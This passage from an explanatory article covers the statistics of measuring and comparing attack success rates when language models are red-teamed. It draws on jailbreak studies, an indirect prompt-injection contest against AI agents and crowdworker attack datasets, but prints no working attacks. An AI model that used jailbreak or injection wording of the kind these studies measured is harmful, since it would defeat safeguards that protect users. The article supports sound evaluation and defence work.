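Developers have good reasons not to publish attack prompts that work. But a reader doesn't need the prompts to run a paired test, only the four counts in the first table. Miller suggests that reports on several models include the correlation between their scores, which is enough to calculate the paired standard error:

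$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\mathrm{SE}_A^2+\mathrm{SE}_B^2-2\,\mathrm{SE}_A\,\mathrm{SE}_B\,\mathrm{Corr}(s_A,s_B)}$$

Here *s<sub>A</sub>* and *s<sub>B</sub>* are the two systems' outcomes on the same prompt. Neither disclosure would tell an attacker how to break either system.

### Intervals for rates near zero

A Wald interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the observed rate, using that rate to estimate the standard error. It works tolerably for rates like 30% and 22% but badly for rates near zero, which are common among well-defended systems. If 2 of 200 attacks succeed, the Wald interval for the success probability runs from −0.4% to 2.4%, even though a probability can't be negative. If none succeed, the estimated standard error is zero, so the interval has zero width and implies that the system can never fail, which 200 failed attacks can't prove.

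Edwin Wilson proposed a better interval in 1927. The true standard error depends on the unknown probability *p*, not on the observed rate. Wilson therefore kept *p* in the formula and asked which values of *p* lie within *z* standard errors of the observed rate, where *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval:

$$\frac{|\mathrm{ASR}-p|}{\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}} \le z$$

Squaring both sides gives a quadratic inequality in *p*, and its two roots are the ends of the interval:

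$$\frac{n\,\mathrm{ASR}+z^2/2}{n+z^2} \;\pm\; \frac{z}{n+z^2}\sqrt{n\,\mathrm{ASR}(1-\mathrm{ASR})+\frac{z^2}{4}}$$

The Wilson interval runs from 24.1% to 36.7% for A and from 16.8% to 28.2% for B. It runs from 0.3% to 3.6% for 2 successes in 200, and from 0% to 1.9% for none. Kahouadji (2025) explains in *A Comprehensive Comparison of the Wald, Wilson, and adjusted Wilson Confidence Intervals* that the interval's midpoint is a weighted average of the observed rate and one half. It is the rate we would get after adding *z*² (nearly four) imaginary observations, half of them successes. Adding them to a test of 200 prompts hardly changes a rate of 30% but nearly doubles a rate of 1%.

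Kahouadji simulated 1,000 samples for each of 99,000 combinations of sample size (up to 1,000) and true rate. The 95% Wald interval covered the true rate in at least 95% of samples for 62% of the combinations, and the 95% Wilson interval did so for 80%. This criterion is strict because, with 1,000 samples, a method whose true coverage was exactly 95% would fall short about half the time by chance. It also favours wide intervals. Still, the simulation gives good reason to prefer Wilson's interval to Wald's.

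For the difference between two independent rates, Robert Newcombe combined two Wilson intervals in 1998. Let *l* and *u* be the lower and upper Wilson limits for each system:

$$L = (\mathrm{ASR}_A-\mathrm{ASR}_B) - \sqrt{(\mathrm{ASR}_A-l_A)^2+(u_B-\mathrm{ASR}_B)^2}$$

$$U = (\mathrm{ASR}_A-\mathrm{ASR}_B) + \sqrt{(u_A-\mathrm{ASR}_A)^2+(\mathrm{ASR}_B-l_B)^2}$$

The true gap is smaller than the observed one if A's true rate is lower than its ASR, or B's is higher. The lower limit *L* therefore depends on how far A's lower limit is below its ASR and how far B's upper limit is above its ASR. We combine these two distances as we combine standard errors, by squaring them, adding the squares and taking the square root. For the invented test, the interval runs from −0.6 to 16.5 points, practically the same as the Wald interval.

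*Optimal confidence interval for the difference between proportions* (Peer and Azriel, 2023) reports that Newcombe's method did well in Newcombe's own comparison of 11 methods. *The Elliptically Optimal Confidence Interval* (Mohammed, 2026) provides more persuasive evidence, because Mohammed was proposing a competing method. It calculates the exact coverage of three 95% intervals, including Mohammed's new one, for two samples of 45 each and a grid of true rates from 12% to 88%. Newcombe's interval had the coverage closest to 95% at 68% of the grid points, and Mohammed writes that the calculations don't support a claim that his own method is generally superior. The Wald interval's coverage was below 95% at almost every point, but usually not by much. It averaged 94.3%, with a minimum of 91.6%.

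Newcombe also devised a version for paired data. *Alternative Confidence Interval Methods Used in the Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives its formula, which subtracts a third term under each root. That term is twice the product of the two distances, multiplied by the correlation between the outcomes. With the correlation of 0.55, the interval runs from 2.2 to 13.8 points, the same as the simpler paired interval after rounding. In this example, the choice between paired and unpaired analysis matters far more than the choice of interval method. The method also matters at ASRs of 1% or 2%, or with far fewer prompts.

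### Overlapping intervals

Two systems' ASRs can differ significantly even when their confidence intervals overlap. A's Wilson interval (24.1% to 36.7%) and B's (16.8% to 28.2%) overlap by about four points, yet the paired test clearly rejects the hypothesis that their ASRs are equal. Charts often show these intervals as error bars, and readers tend to conclude from overlapping bars that the systems don't differ.

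Two Wald intervals stop overlapping only when the gap between the two rates exceeds the sum of the intervals' half-widths. In the invented test, that sum is 1.96 × (3.24 + 2.93), or 12.1 points. The unpaired test requires a gap of only about 8.6 points because it adds the squares of the standard errors. This accounts for how seldom two independent errors are both extreme in opposite directions. The paired test requires about 5.8 points because it also removes the variation that the systems share. The observed gap of 8 points is enough only for the paired test.

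Greenland and colleagues show that two independent estimates can differ significantly even when their 95% intervals overlap. In their example, the intervals are 1.04 to 4.96 and 4.16 to 19.84, and a test of the difference gives a *p*-value of 0.03. They add that if two 95% intervals don't overlap, the difference is significant at the 5% level under the same assumptions. They also say that the difference is not significant if one interval contains the other estimate, but paired data can break this rule. If 50 attacks had succeeded against B, all of them among the 60 that succeeded against A, B's ASR of 25% would lie inside A's interval, but the discordant counts would be 10 and 0, with an exact *p*-value of 0.002.

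*Performance of Cloud-Hosted Large Vision-Language Models on the Japanese National Examination* gives a Wilson interval for each model's accuracy and states that checking whether the intervals overlap is not a formal comparison of the models. An error bar on each ASR shows only how precisely that system's rate was measured. A chart needs a separate interval to show the precision of the difference between two ASRs.

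### What the *p*-value means

The exact *p*-value of 0.011 is how often equal general rates would produce a split at least as uneven as 26 to 10, if every other assumption held. The calculation assumes equal rates, so it can't show how probable equal rates are. For this reason, Greenland and colleagues reject reading the *p*-value as a 1.1% chance that the rates are equal, or that the gap is due to chance.

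Suppose a team unknowingly tests a system against an exact copy of itself. About one test in a hundred will still produce a *p*-value near 0.01 or lower, even though the probability that the two rates are equal is 100%. To calculate the probability that A and B have equal rates, we would need to know how plausible equal rates were before the test, which is the starting point of a Bayesian analysis.

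Greenland and colleagues describe the *p*-value as a test of the whole statistical model, including the assumption that nobody selected the result for its small *p*-value. A low value means the data would be unusual under the model, but it doesn't identify which part of the model is wrong. The rates may differ, the judge may have been stricter with A, the 200 prompts may have been variations on a few ideas, or someone may have compared many pairs of systems and reported only this one.

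Both analyses of the invented test's 400 responses estimate the gap at 8 points. Their *p*-values, about 0.07 and 0.01, differ only because the estimated uncertainty differs, so it would be a mistake to say that one analysis found a difference and the other found none. Greenland and colleagues make the same point with two trials that both observe a difference of 3. The trials' findings agree perfectly, although one has a standard error of 2 and a *p*-value of 0.13 and the other has a standard error of 1 and a *p*-value of 0.003. The team should use the paired analysis because both systems faced the same prompts, and it should make that choice before seeing either *p*-value.

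### What the interval adds

A *p*-value depends on both the size of a gap and the precision of the test. In a second invented test, with 12,800 prompts, 1,216 succeed only against system C and 1,088 only against system D. McNemar's *z* is 128/48, or 2.67, the same as for A and B, so the *p*-value is also the same. But the gap is now 1 percentage point, with an interval from 0.3 to 1.7, and a buyer might reasonably ignore it.

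We can test whether the gap is zero, or any other value, by measuring how many standard errors that value lies from the observed 8 points. The 95% interval consists of all the values that this test does not reject at the 5% level. For A and B, the test rejects gaps of 0 and 15 points, but not gaps of 3 or 13.

*Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review of how people interpret statistical results, finds some evidence that people who see estimates with confidence intervals make fewer mistakes than those who see significance tests. People shown intervals were less likely to state flatly that an effect did or didn't exist, and more likely to discuss how large it might be. But a high proportion still overstated how certain they could be that the interval contained the true value.

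Suppose a buyer would pay more for system B only if its general rate were at least 5 points lower than A's. The statistically significant result (*p* = 0.01) is good evidence that A's rate is higher, but not that the gap is at least 5 points. The interval runs from 2.2 to 13.8 points, so the true gap could plausibly be 3 points or 10. A test of the hypothesis that the gap is exactly 5 points gives *z* = (8 − 5)/2.95 ≈ 1.02 and a *p*-value of about 0.31.

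## How many attacks are needed to tell two systems apart?

A buyer who cares about a difference of 5 percentage points needs a test that is likely to detect one. A test's power is the probability that it gives a significant result when there is a true difference of a stated size. Researchers conventionally aim for 80% power, which means missing the difference one time in five.

A gap is significant at the 5% level if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true gap were exactly 1.96 standard errors, chance would push the observed gap below the threshold about half the time, so the power would be only 50%. For 80% power, the true gap has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.80 in all. With one try per prompt and separate prompts for each system, we can put the standard error from the unpaired test into this condition and solve for *n*, the number of prompts per system:

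$$n = (1.96+0.84)^2\;\frac{p_A(1-p_A)+p_B(1-p_B)}{(p_A-p_B)^2}$$

For attack success probabilities of 30% and 25%, this gives

$$n = 7.85 \times \frac{0.21+0.1875}{0.05^2} \approx 1{,}250$$

and for 2% and 1%,

$$n = 7.85 \times \frac{0.0196+0.0099}{0.01^2} \approx 2{,}300$$

Because the gap is squared, detecting a gap half as large takes about four times as many prompts. When successes are rare, a test's ability to tell two systems apart depends roughly on how many successes it produces. The test of 2% against 1% would yield about 46 successes against one system and 23 against the other. For 1% against 0.5%, the team needs about 4,700 prompts per system to get about the same numbers of successes.

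### What an underpowered test does

Few public prompt sets are that large. Kaur simulated how often eight safety test suites would detect a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%. The 400 HarmBench prompts would detect it 19% of the time, and the 520 prompts of AdvBench, another public collection of harmful requests, would detect it 23% of the time. None of the eight suites reached 80% power. When the higher rate was 8% instead of 1%, half had adequate power.

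An underpowered test also exaggerates the differences it does detect. With 520 prompts per system and true rates of 1% and 0.5%, the standard error of the gap is about 0.53 points, so an observed gap must exceed about one point to be significant. Every significant result in the right direction therefore makes the gap look at least twice as large as it is.

In a typical case from *A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models* (2026), one attacker model had an ASR of 2.47% against Llama 3.1 8B and 1.67% against the larger Llama 3.1 70B. The published Wilson intervals are consistent with about 1,500 attempts on each system, which gives a *p*-value of about 0.12 in an unpaired test. If the true rates equaled the observed ones, that test would have needed about 5,000 prompts per system for 80% power.

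### How pairing changes the requirement

If both systems face the same prompts, the sum of the two variances in the formula gives way to the variance of the difference on a single prompt. Let *q* be the probability that a prompt succeeds against exactly one of the two systems, and δ the true gap. Then

$$n = 7.85 \times \frac{q-\delta^2}{\delta^2}$$

Two pairs of systems with the same rates can need very different numbers of prompts, depending on how far the successful attacks overlap:

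| Success probabilities (A and B) | Unpaired | Paired, outcomes correlated at 0.5 | Paired, every success against B also succeeds against A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% and 25% | 1,250 | 625 | 150 |
| 2% and 1% | 2,300 | 1,200 | 780 |
| 1% and 0.5% | 4,700 | 2,500 | 1,600 |

In the 200-prompt example, pairing would have raised the power to detect a true gap of 8 points from about 45% to more than 75%. Chandrahas includes a power calculation in the evalci library, with a simulation for correlated outcomes, but warns that its correlation setting is a simplification and gives only a rough guide.

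Miller gives a version of the paired formula that also covers repeated tries:

$$n = 7.85 \times \frac{\omega^2+\sigma_A^2/K_A+\sigma_B^2/K_B}{\delta^2}$$

Here ω² is the variance across prompts of the difference *p<sub>A</sub>* − *p<sub>B</sub>*, σ² is each system's average within-prompt variance, and *K* is the number of tries per prompt. In one of Miller's examples, raising the tries per question from one to ten on a 198-question test reduces the smallest difference it can detect with 80% power from 13.2 points to 7.5.

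Miller recommends doing this calculation before running a test. If the number of questions is fixed, evaluators can work out the smallest detectable difference and decide whether the test is worth running. Miller also suggests that new tests contain at least 1,000 questions, because detecting a 3-point difference takes 969 in a worked example with ω² = 1/9. That value comes from the error in the correlation example described earlier, and the correct value of 1/12 gives about 730 questions. A thousand is still a reasonable target for paired tests of moderate rates, but it is too few to distinguish 2% from 1% unless the attacks that succeed against the two systems overlap heavily.

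### Why the usual intervals fail in small tests

The sample-size formula and the Wald interval both rely on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent results is approximately normally distributed. The approximation can be poor in a small test. To measure how poor, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, drew 100 true success rates at random between 0 and 1. For each rate, they simulated 200 tests at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). Even with 100 questions, the 95% interval based on the theorem contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time.

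When no attacks succeed, the interval has zero width because the results have no variation from which to estimate a standard error. The bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the observed results, also gives an interval of zero width because every resample contains only failures.

For a single system, Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one. They consider the exact Clopper-Pearson interval, whose coverage of the true rate never falls below the stated confidence level, needlessly wide. They recommend Bayesian intervals for comparing two systems on few prompts. They acknowledge that Newcombe's method is better than the normal approximation but object that standard software libraries don't include it.

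The simulations provide stronger evidence against the normal approximation than for any one replacement. They favour the Bayesian method somewhat, because the true rates came from the same uniform distribution that the Bayesian analysis assumed. Bowyer and colleagues repeated them with other distributions, including one centred near 17%. The Bayesian intervals were then too wide in the smallest tests, but this improved quickly with more data, and their coverage generally did not fall below that of the normal approximation.

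### A Bayesian comparison of two small samples

Suppose a team tries 50 attacks on system E and another 50 on system F. Three succeed against E and none against F, so the ASRs are 6% and 0%.

A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, a probability distribution that describes what the analyst thinks about the success rate before seeing the data. The uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), treats every rate from 0 to 1 as equally plausible. After *s* successes in *n* tries, the updated distribution, or posterior, is

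$$\mathrm{Beta}(1+s,\; 1+n-s)$$

This has the same effect as adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each system's data. The posterior is Beta(4, 48) for E, with a mean of 7.7%, and Beta(1, 51) for F, with a mean of 1.9%.

To compare the systems, Bowyer and colleagues draw a few thousand pairs of rates from the two posteriors and count how often one system's rate is higher. In this case, we can calculate the answer exactly. The probability that F's rate exceeds some value *x* is (1 − *x*)<sup>51</sup>, and averaging this over the posterior for E gives

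$$P(p_F>p_E) = \frac{48\cdot 49\cdot 50\cdot 51}{99\cdot 100\cdot 101\cdot 102} \approx 0.059$$

So the probability that E has the higher rate is about 94%. Unlike a *p*-value, this describes the two rates directly, but it depends on the prior. Under the uniform prior, a 90% success rate is as plausible as 1%, which is odd for a well-defended system. A Beta(1, 19) prior, with an average of 5%, lowers the estimated rates to 5.7% and 1.4%, but the probability that E's rate is higher stays at 94%.

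E has a 94% probability of being worse, but how much worse is uncertain. Under the uniform prior, the 95% interval for the difference runs from −1.6 to 14.8 points. A buyer who had to choose with no other information should prefer F, but these 100 attacks only weakly support a published claim that F is safer.

The calculation treats the two sets of results as independent. If both systems had faced the same 50 prompts, the analyst would also have to model the correlation between their outcomes. Bowyer and colleagues provide code for that.

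### Fisher's exact test and zero successes

Fisher's exact test, another method for small samples, avoids the normal approximation by taking the total number of successes as given. There were three successes in 100 attempts. If the systems were equally vulnerable, each success would be as likely to fall on any one attempt as on any other, so the probability that all three fall on E is

$$\frac{50}{100}\times\frac{49}{99}\times\frac{48}{98} \approx 0.12$$

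Three successes against F and none against E would be just as extreme, so the two-sided *p*-value is about 0.24, and the difference between 0% and 6% is not statistically significant. With no successes in 50 attacks on F, five successes against E would give a *p*-value of 0.056, and significance would require six, an ASR of 12%.

The one-sided *p*-value of 0.12 from Fisher's test is about twice the Bayesian probability of 0.059 that F has the higher rate. The difference arises because Fisher's test is equivalent to a Bayesian analysis with very conservative priors, a 1969 result that Bowyer and colleagues cite. In this example, the priors add one imaginary failed attack against E and one imaginary successful attack against F, which narrows the gap. The verdict does not depend on Fisher's test being conservative, because the unpaired *z* test also gives a *p*-value above 0.05, although it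 is unreliable with so few successes.

Zero successes do give an upper bound on a system's rate. If the true rate is *p*, then *n* independent attacks all fail with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The one-sided 95% upper bound is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

$$p_{\text{upper}} = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Zero successes in 100 attacks put an upper bound of about 3% on the true success rate. For system F, with none in 50, the bound is 5.8%, almost the same as the ASR of system E. Kaur calculates a bound of 0.57% for no successes on 520 prompts. But if the true rate were 0.1%, 520 prompts would still produce no successes 59% of the time.

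Putting an upper limit on one system's attack success rate takes far fewer prompts than comparing two systems. Kaur finds that 299 prompts with no successful attack are enough to rule out a rate of 1% at the 5% level, whereas distinguishing 1% from 0.5% with 80% power takes 4,670 prompts per system. A developer whose system resists all 500 prompts in a test can claim a low rate for attacks like those tested, but usually can't claim a lower rate than a competitor whose system failed once or twice.

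### When can we say that two systems are equally vulnerable?

In *PresenceBench* (2026), a language model failed a minimum safety standard in 6 of 72 cases with an added layer of orchestration and in 1 of 72 without it. Fisher's test gave a *p*-value of 0.116, and the 95% interval for the difference ran from −0.6 to 15.7 percentage points. The paper rightly does not claim that orchestration makes the model less safe. Concluding that it doesn't would be just as wrong, because the data are compatible with a 15-point increase in the failure rate.

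A non-significant result does not prove that two systems are equally vulnerable. If it did, anyone could show that a system was as safe as its rival by running a tiny test, because, as *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) puts it, "with a small enough evaluation, nothing is detectable".

An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The analyst first chooses a margin *m*, the largest difference that would not matter in practice, and then tests the hypothesis that the true difference is at least that large:

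$$H_0: |p_A-p_B| \ge m$$

The usual method for showing equivalence is two one-sided tests, or TOST. One tests whether the difference is above −*m* and the other whether it is below *m*, each at the 5% level. If both are significant, the analyst can declare the systems equivalent within the margin *m*. In practice, the analyst checks whether the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −*m* and *m*. The interval is 90% because each test leaves out 5% at one end.

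Showing that two systems have similar attack success rates can take more prompts than finding a difference. If both systems have a true rate of 30%, an unpaired equivalence test needs about 1,440 prompts per system to have 80% power to show that the rates are within 5 percentage points of each other. If both true rates are 2% and the margin is 1 point, it needs about 3,400 per system.

*SafeStart* (Potraghloo, Shokoufa and colleagues, 2026) applied this reasoning to attack success rates. Many open-weight models process each token with a few of their many "expert" subnetworks, and operators can speed these models up by using fewer experts. On 889 harmful requests combined with a jailbreak (wording meant to defeat a model's refusals), using fewer experts raised three models' ASRs by 5.8 to 21.4 points. When the models instead used all the experts at the start of each response and fewer afterwards,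 their ASRs were 0.6, 0.8 and 2.6 points higher than those of the original models.

Each modified model was tested for non-inferiority, meaning that its ASR was less than 3 points higher than the original's. This takes only one of the two one-sided tests, because a modified model that is safer than the original also counts as non-inferior. Two models passed. The third had an estimated increase of 2.6 points but did not pass, because the data could not rule out an increase of 3 points or more.

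Choosing the margin is a judgement about harm, and the analyst should make it before seeing the results. Potraghloo and colleagues fixed theirs after running the first two models but before generating the 889 responses. They found that repeated runs of the same unmodified model could differ by as much as 2.75 points on a smaller set of prompts, so a much narrower margin would have been hard to test. Outside red teaming, *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) justifies a margin of 3 points on a 100-point quality scale partly on the grounds that it is only about a fifth of the standard deviation of the scores.

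Some researchers instead report the smallest margin that their data would have passed. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) does this but calls the results "exclusion bounds" because they show which differences the data rule out, without showing that the remaining ones are negligible. When a bound is too wide to be useful, the paper calls the result inconclusive.

The difference between two systems can also be statistically significant even when it is small enough for them to count as equivalent. On the puzzle benchmark *NOLLI* (2026), four models performed significantly differently in English and Korean by McNemar's test, but the differences were at most 4.8 points, within the 10-point equivalence margin.

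### Planning from earlier results

All these sample sizes depend on quantities unknown before the test, such as the success rates and how much the successful attacks overlap. A team can estimate them from a small pilot or from earlier tests of similar systems. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) checked how well such estimates predict an evaluation's precision when its problems share sources, for instance when many are versions of one template.

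Qiu used GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems generated from templates. From a pilot on 15 of the original questions, Qiu predicted the standard deviation of a model's score on 100 problems built from other questions:

| How the 100 problems are chosen | Predicted standard deviation | Measured standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 100 templates, 1 problem each | 2.6 points | 2.6 points |
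| 50 templates, 2 problems each | 3.9 points | 3.9 points |
| 20 templates, 5 problems each | 6.4 points | 6.5 points |
| 10 templates, 10 problems each | 9.1 points | 9.1 points |

These are medians over 20 ways of splitting the questions between the pilot and the check. Individual predictions of how much the standard deviation would grow, relative to the 100-template design, were off by as much as 16%. The predictions also had to account for the share of the available templates that each design used. A textbook formula that ignores this share gave results that were 13% to 21% too low.

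The pilot took 2,560 responses, more than the 1,600 required for one 100-problem evaluation, so Qiu recommends running a pilot only if the team will reuse the estimates. Using earlier results requires no new responses. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, the published results of ten systems predicted how much less precise another system's score would typically be if 40 tasks came from only a few code repositories. The median prediction was within 3% of the measured value when the tasks came from at least two repositories, and results from three systems predicted the loss of precision nearly as well as results from ten. However, the loss varied considerably between systems, so a team should re-estimate it once it has its own results.

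Neither benchmark contains attacks. The method also worked less well when a problem counted as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeded. In that case, 95% intervals widened using the pilot covered the true score only 85% of the time with 20 templates and 76% with ten. Red teams often count an attack as successful if any attempt succeeds, so they should test the method on their own data before relying on it.

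## What if the attacks are not independent of one another?

The 200-prompt test that found a significant difference between systems A and B assumed that the prompts were independent. Suppose the team had written five versions of each of 40 attack goals. A system that helps with a phishing website when asked one way will often help when asked another way, so results for the same goal tend to agree. Statisticians call such a group of results a cluster.

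Templates create clusters too, because a template that defeats a system on one goal will often defeat it on others. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 36 variants of one attack on the open-weight model Mistral-7B, using the same 100 prompts for each. The best variant had an ASR of 81%, about five times the average. A team that used a single variant would have 100 results but a sample of only one variant.

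Repeated tries of one prompt form a cluster because they share a success probability. One person's attempts also form a cluster because they share that person's skill and often a few favourite ideas. An attempt can belong to several clusters at once, such as those sharing its goal, its template or its tester.

### The clustered standard error

The ordinary standard error is based on how far each result deviates from the average. The clustered version also takes into account whether results in the same cluster deviate in the same direction. For a paired comparison, Miller gives it as

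$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c\sum_i\sum_j (d_{ic}-\bar d\,)(d_{jc}-\bar d\,)}$$

Here *d<sub>ic</sub>* is the difference between the two systems' outcomes on wording *i* of goal *c* (1, 0 or −1), *d̄* is the average difference, and *n* is the number of prompts. Both *i* and *j* run over all the wordings of a goal. The products where *i* and *j* are the same wording are squared deviations, which alone would give nearly the ordinary standard error. A product for two different wordings is positive if both differences are above the average or both are below it.

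The formula simplifies if every cluster has the same size *m*. Let σ² be the variance of a single difference, and ρ the intraclass correlation, which is the correlation between two differences from the same cluster. Each of the *n*/*m* clusters contributes *m* squares, worth σ² on average, and *m*(*m* − 1) products of different wordings, worth ρσ² on average:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar d\,) = \frac{1}{n^2}\cdot\frac{n}{m}\left[m\sigma^2+m(m-1)\rho\sigma^2\right] = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,\left[1+(m-1)\rho\right]$$

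The factor 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ is called the design effect. It is 1 if results in the same cluster are unrelated and *m* if they are always identical. Dividing *n* by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent results that would be equally informative.

### The 200 prompts as 40 goals

If the paired differences correlate at 0.5 within a goal, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3. The standard error grows by a factor of √3, or 1.73, from 2.95 to 5.11 points. The 95% interval for the 8-point gap becomes about −2 to 18 points, and the *p*-value rises from about 0.01 to 0.12. The 200 prompts provide about as much information as 67 independent ones, which is too little to establish a difference here.

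The following pattern would produce a correlation of about 0.5:

| Wordings on which only one system failed | Goals where only A failed | Goals where only B failed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 3 | 0 |
| 3 of 5 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 of 5 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 of 5 | 5 | 6 |
| **Total prompts** | **26** | **10** |

The prompt totals are the same as before, but 15 of the 26 prompts that succeeded only against A come from three goals. A did worse on ten goals and B on eight. A different set of 40 goals might easily include none like those three, or several on which B does worse.

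A simpler method is to average the five differences for each goal and apply the ordinary paired formula to the 40 averages. When all clusters are the same size, this gives almost exactly the clustered standard error.

The relevant correlation is between the differences in the two systems' outcomes, not between the outcomes. If a goal succeeds against both systems in every wording, its outcomes agree perfectly but its differences are all zero, so pairing has already removed that similarity. The remaining correlation comes from some goals tending to succeed against one system and not the other, and it may be weaker. With five wordings per goal, the gap between A and B would stay significant if this correlation, ρ, were below about 0.23.

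At ρ = 0.5, writing more wordings of the 40 goals would not make the 8-point gap significant, because even with unlimited wordings the standard error would fall only to about 4.7 points. With 200 separate goals in one wording each, it would be 2.95 points. When planning a test, the team should therefore multiply the number of prompts it would need if they were independent by the expected design effect. Telling 30% from 25% in a paired test would then take 1,875 prompts instead of 625, or 375 goals in five wordings each.

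### How strongly do real test items cluster?

Miller compared clustered and ordinary standard errors for Anthropic models on three public tests. DROP and RACE-H have several questions about each reading passage, and MGSM has school mathematics questions translated into several languages.

| Test | Questions | Clusters | Ordinary SE | Clustered SE | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 |
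| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 |

Squaring the ratios gives the design effects. If the clusters in each test were equal in size, the design effects would imply intraclass correlations of roughly 0.5 for DROP, 0.3 for MGSM and 0.1 for RACE-H. Of the three, MGSM is most like a set of attacks that repeats each goal in several wordings, and its 2,500 questions give about as much precision as 700 independent ones.

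Qiu found an even wider range, from a correlation of about 0.74 within a template on GSM-Symbolic to about 0.04 within a code repository on SWE-bench Verified. When 100 GSM-Symbolic problems came from only ten templates, the ordinary 95% interval covered the true score 51% of the time.

These are correlations between scores on ordinary tests, not between paired differences in attack outcomes, so a red team has to estimate ρ from its own results. Rewordings that change a few words are probably more like GSM-Symbolic's templates, and goals that share only a broad topic are probably more like the repositories, but this is a guess.

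### Does every run count towards the sample size?

In *The Great Pretender*, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) studied how randomness affects the ASRs of four automated attacks. They ran each attack with five random seeds, numbers that determine the random choices in a run. For the Wilson intervals described in their appendix, they count 1,000 prompts with five seeds each as 5,000 results. At an ASR of 50%, such an interval extends 1.4 percentage points either way.

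That count is defensible for the fixed-set rate, because the outcomes of the 5,000 runs are then the only source of randomness. The interval is slightly too wide, because the Wilson formula treats every run as having the same success probability. If the probabilities were spread uniformly between 0 and 1, the correct margin would be about 1.1 points.

For the general rate, the five runs of a prompt form a cluster, and the design effect is 1 + 4ρ. In the uniform case, the variance between prompts is 1/12 out of a total of 1/4, so ρ is 1/3, the design effect is 2.33 and the margin is 2.1 points. If every prompt either always succeeded or always failed, ρ would be 1 and the margin would be 3.1 points, the same as for 1,000 prompts run once each, because the other 4,000 runs would add no information.

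The number of prompts is also uncertain. Monteuuis and colleagues partly attribute a 50-point difference in ASR between seeds in one configuration to a "small 10-prompt evaluation set", but that remark may apply to only some of the experiments. With ten prompts and five seeds, a Wilson interval around 50% would run from 37% to 63% if all 50 results were independent, and from 24% to 76% if each prompt gave the same result with every seed.

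### Differences between human testers

Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, collected 38,961 attacks on Anthropic's models from 324 crowdworkers. About 50 workers made some 80% of the attacks. Most workers were paid per set of five conversations, and some saved time by reusing a fill-in-the-blank template that asked for insults.

When clusters differ in size, *m* in the design effect must be the sum of the squared cluster sizes divided by *n*. This is the average size of the cluster that a result belongs to, which depends mostly on the large clusters. In this dataset, the average tester made 120 attacks, but the average attack came from someone who made at least 500 or so. Even an intraclass correlation of 0.01 would produce a design effect of about 6.

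Ganguli and colleagues estimated each tester's effectiveness and found that some were particularly good at eliciting harmful responses. Their main comparisons between models held up when they controlled for these differences. Assigning testers to models at random helped, because no model was systematically given the stronger attackers. If one team attacks system A and another attacks system B, nobody can separate the teams' skill from the systems' vulnerability. If every tester attacks both systems, much of the difference in skill cancels out, just as prompt difficulty does in a paired comparison.

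Public contests are more uneven. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, give the full results of the agent-hijacking contest that CAISI summarised. They warn that a few skilled participants disproportionately influenced the results. They removed exact duplicates but kept attempts that repeated one strategy in different words, because it was unclear how to deduplicate them. In a selection of 2,679 successful attacks, they found 63 nearly identical ones, all from one participant, that worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

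The participants made 271,588 attempts, and most of the 13 models faced between 130 and 160 people, or roughly 140 attempts per person on each model. If ρ were 0.05, the design effect would be about 8 even if everyone had been equally active, and the standard error would be nearly three times as large as if the attempts were independent. Dziemian and colleagues found no clear relationship between a model's ASR and its number of attackers, and the models' ranking stayed largely the same throughout the contest. Uneven attention is therefore less likely to explain the ranking, but one person's attempts may still be correlated.

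Small studies also find differences between people but can't measure them well. In *PersonaTeaming* (2026), one of the 11 participants achieved four successful attacks and another achieved none. In *STAR* (2024), testers who belonged to the demographic group that an attack concerned succeeded 41% of the time, compared with 35% for other testers (*p* = 0.10). When only violations of the rule under attack were counted, group members succeeded less often than other testers, at 26% compared with 29%.

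*Risk Psychology & Cyber-Attack Tactics* (2025), a study of people attacking computer networks, attributes 25.5% of the variance in how often participants used each technique to stable differences between them. This figure measures activity rather than success, but it suggests that a correlation of 0.25 between one person's attempts is not absurd. The effect of such a correlation depends on how many attempts each person makes. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026), 20 people made 82 attempts, about four each. A correlation of 0.25 would give that study a design effect of only about 1.8, compared with about 36 at 140 attempts per person.

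### Mixed-effects models

A clustered standard error corrects the interval but doesn't estimate how much the clusters differ, which a mixed-effects model does. Mobility Engineering Tech's *The Purpose of Mixed-Effects Models in Test and Evaluation* describes the simplest kind, the random-intercept model, with an example from defence testing. Each day of a trial has its own deviation from the overall average, and modelling these deviations lets analysts generalize beyond the days they observed.

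Keller and colleagues use generalized linear mixed models, which extend the method to outcomes such as right or wrong. These models work with log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of success divided by the probability of failure. For two systems and several wordings per goal, a model of this type could be

$$\log\frac{p_{gs}}{1-p_{gs}} = \mu_s+u_g+v_{gs}$$

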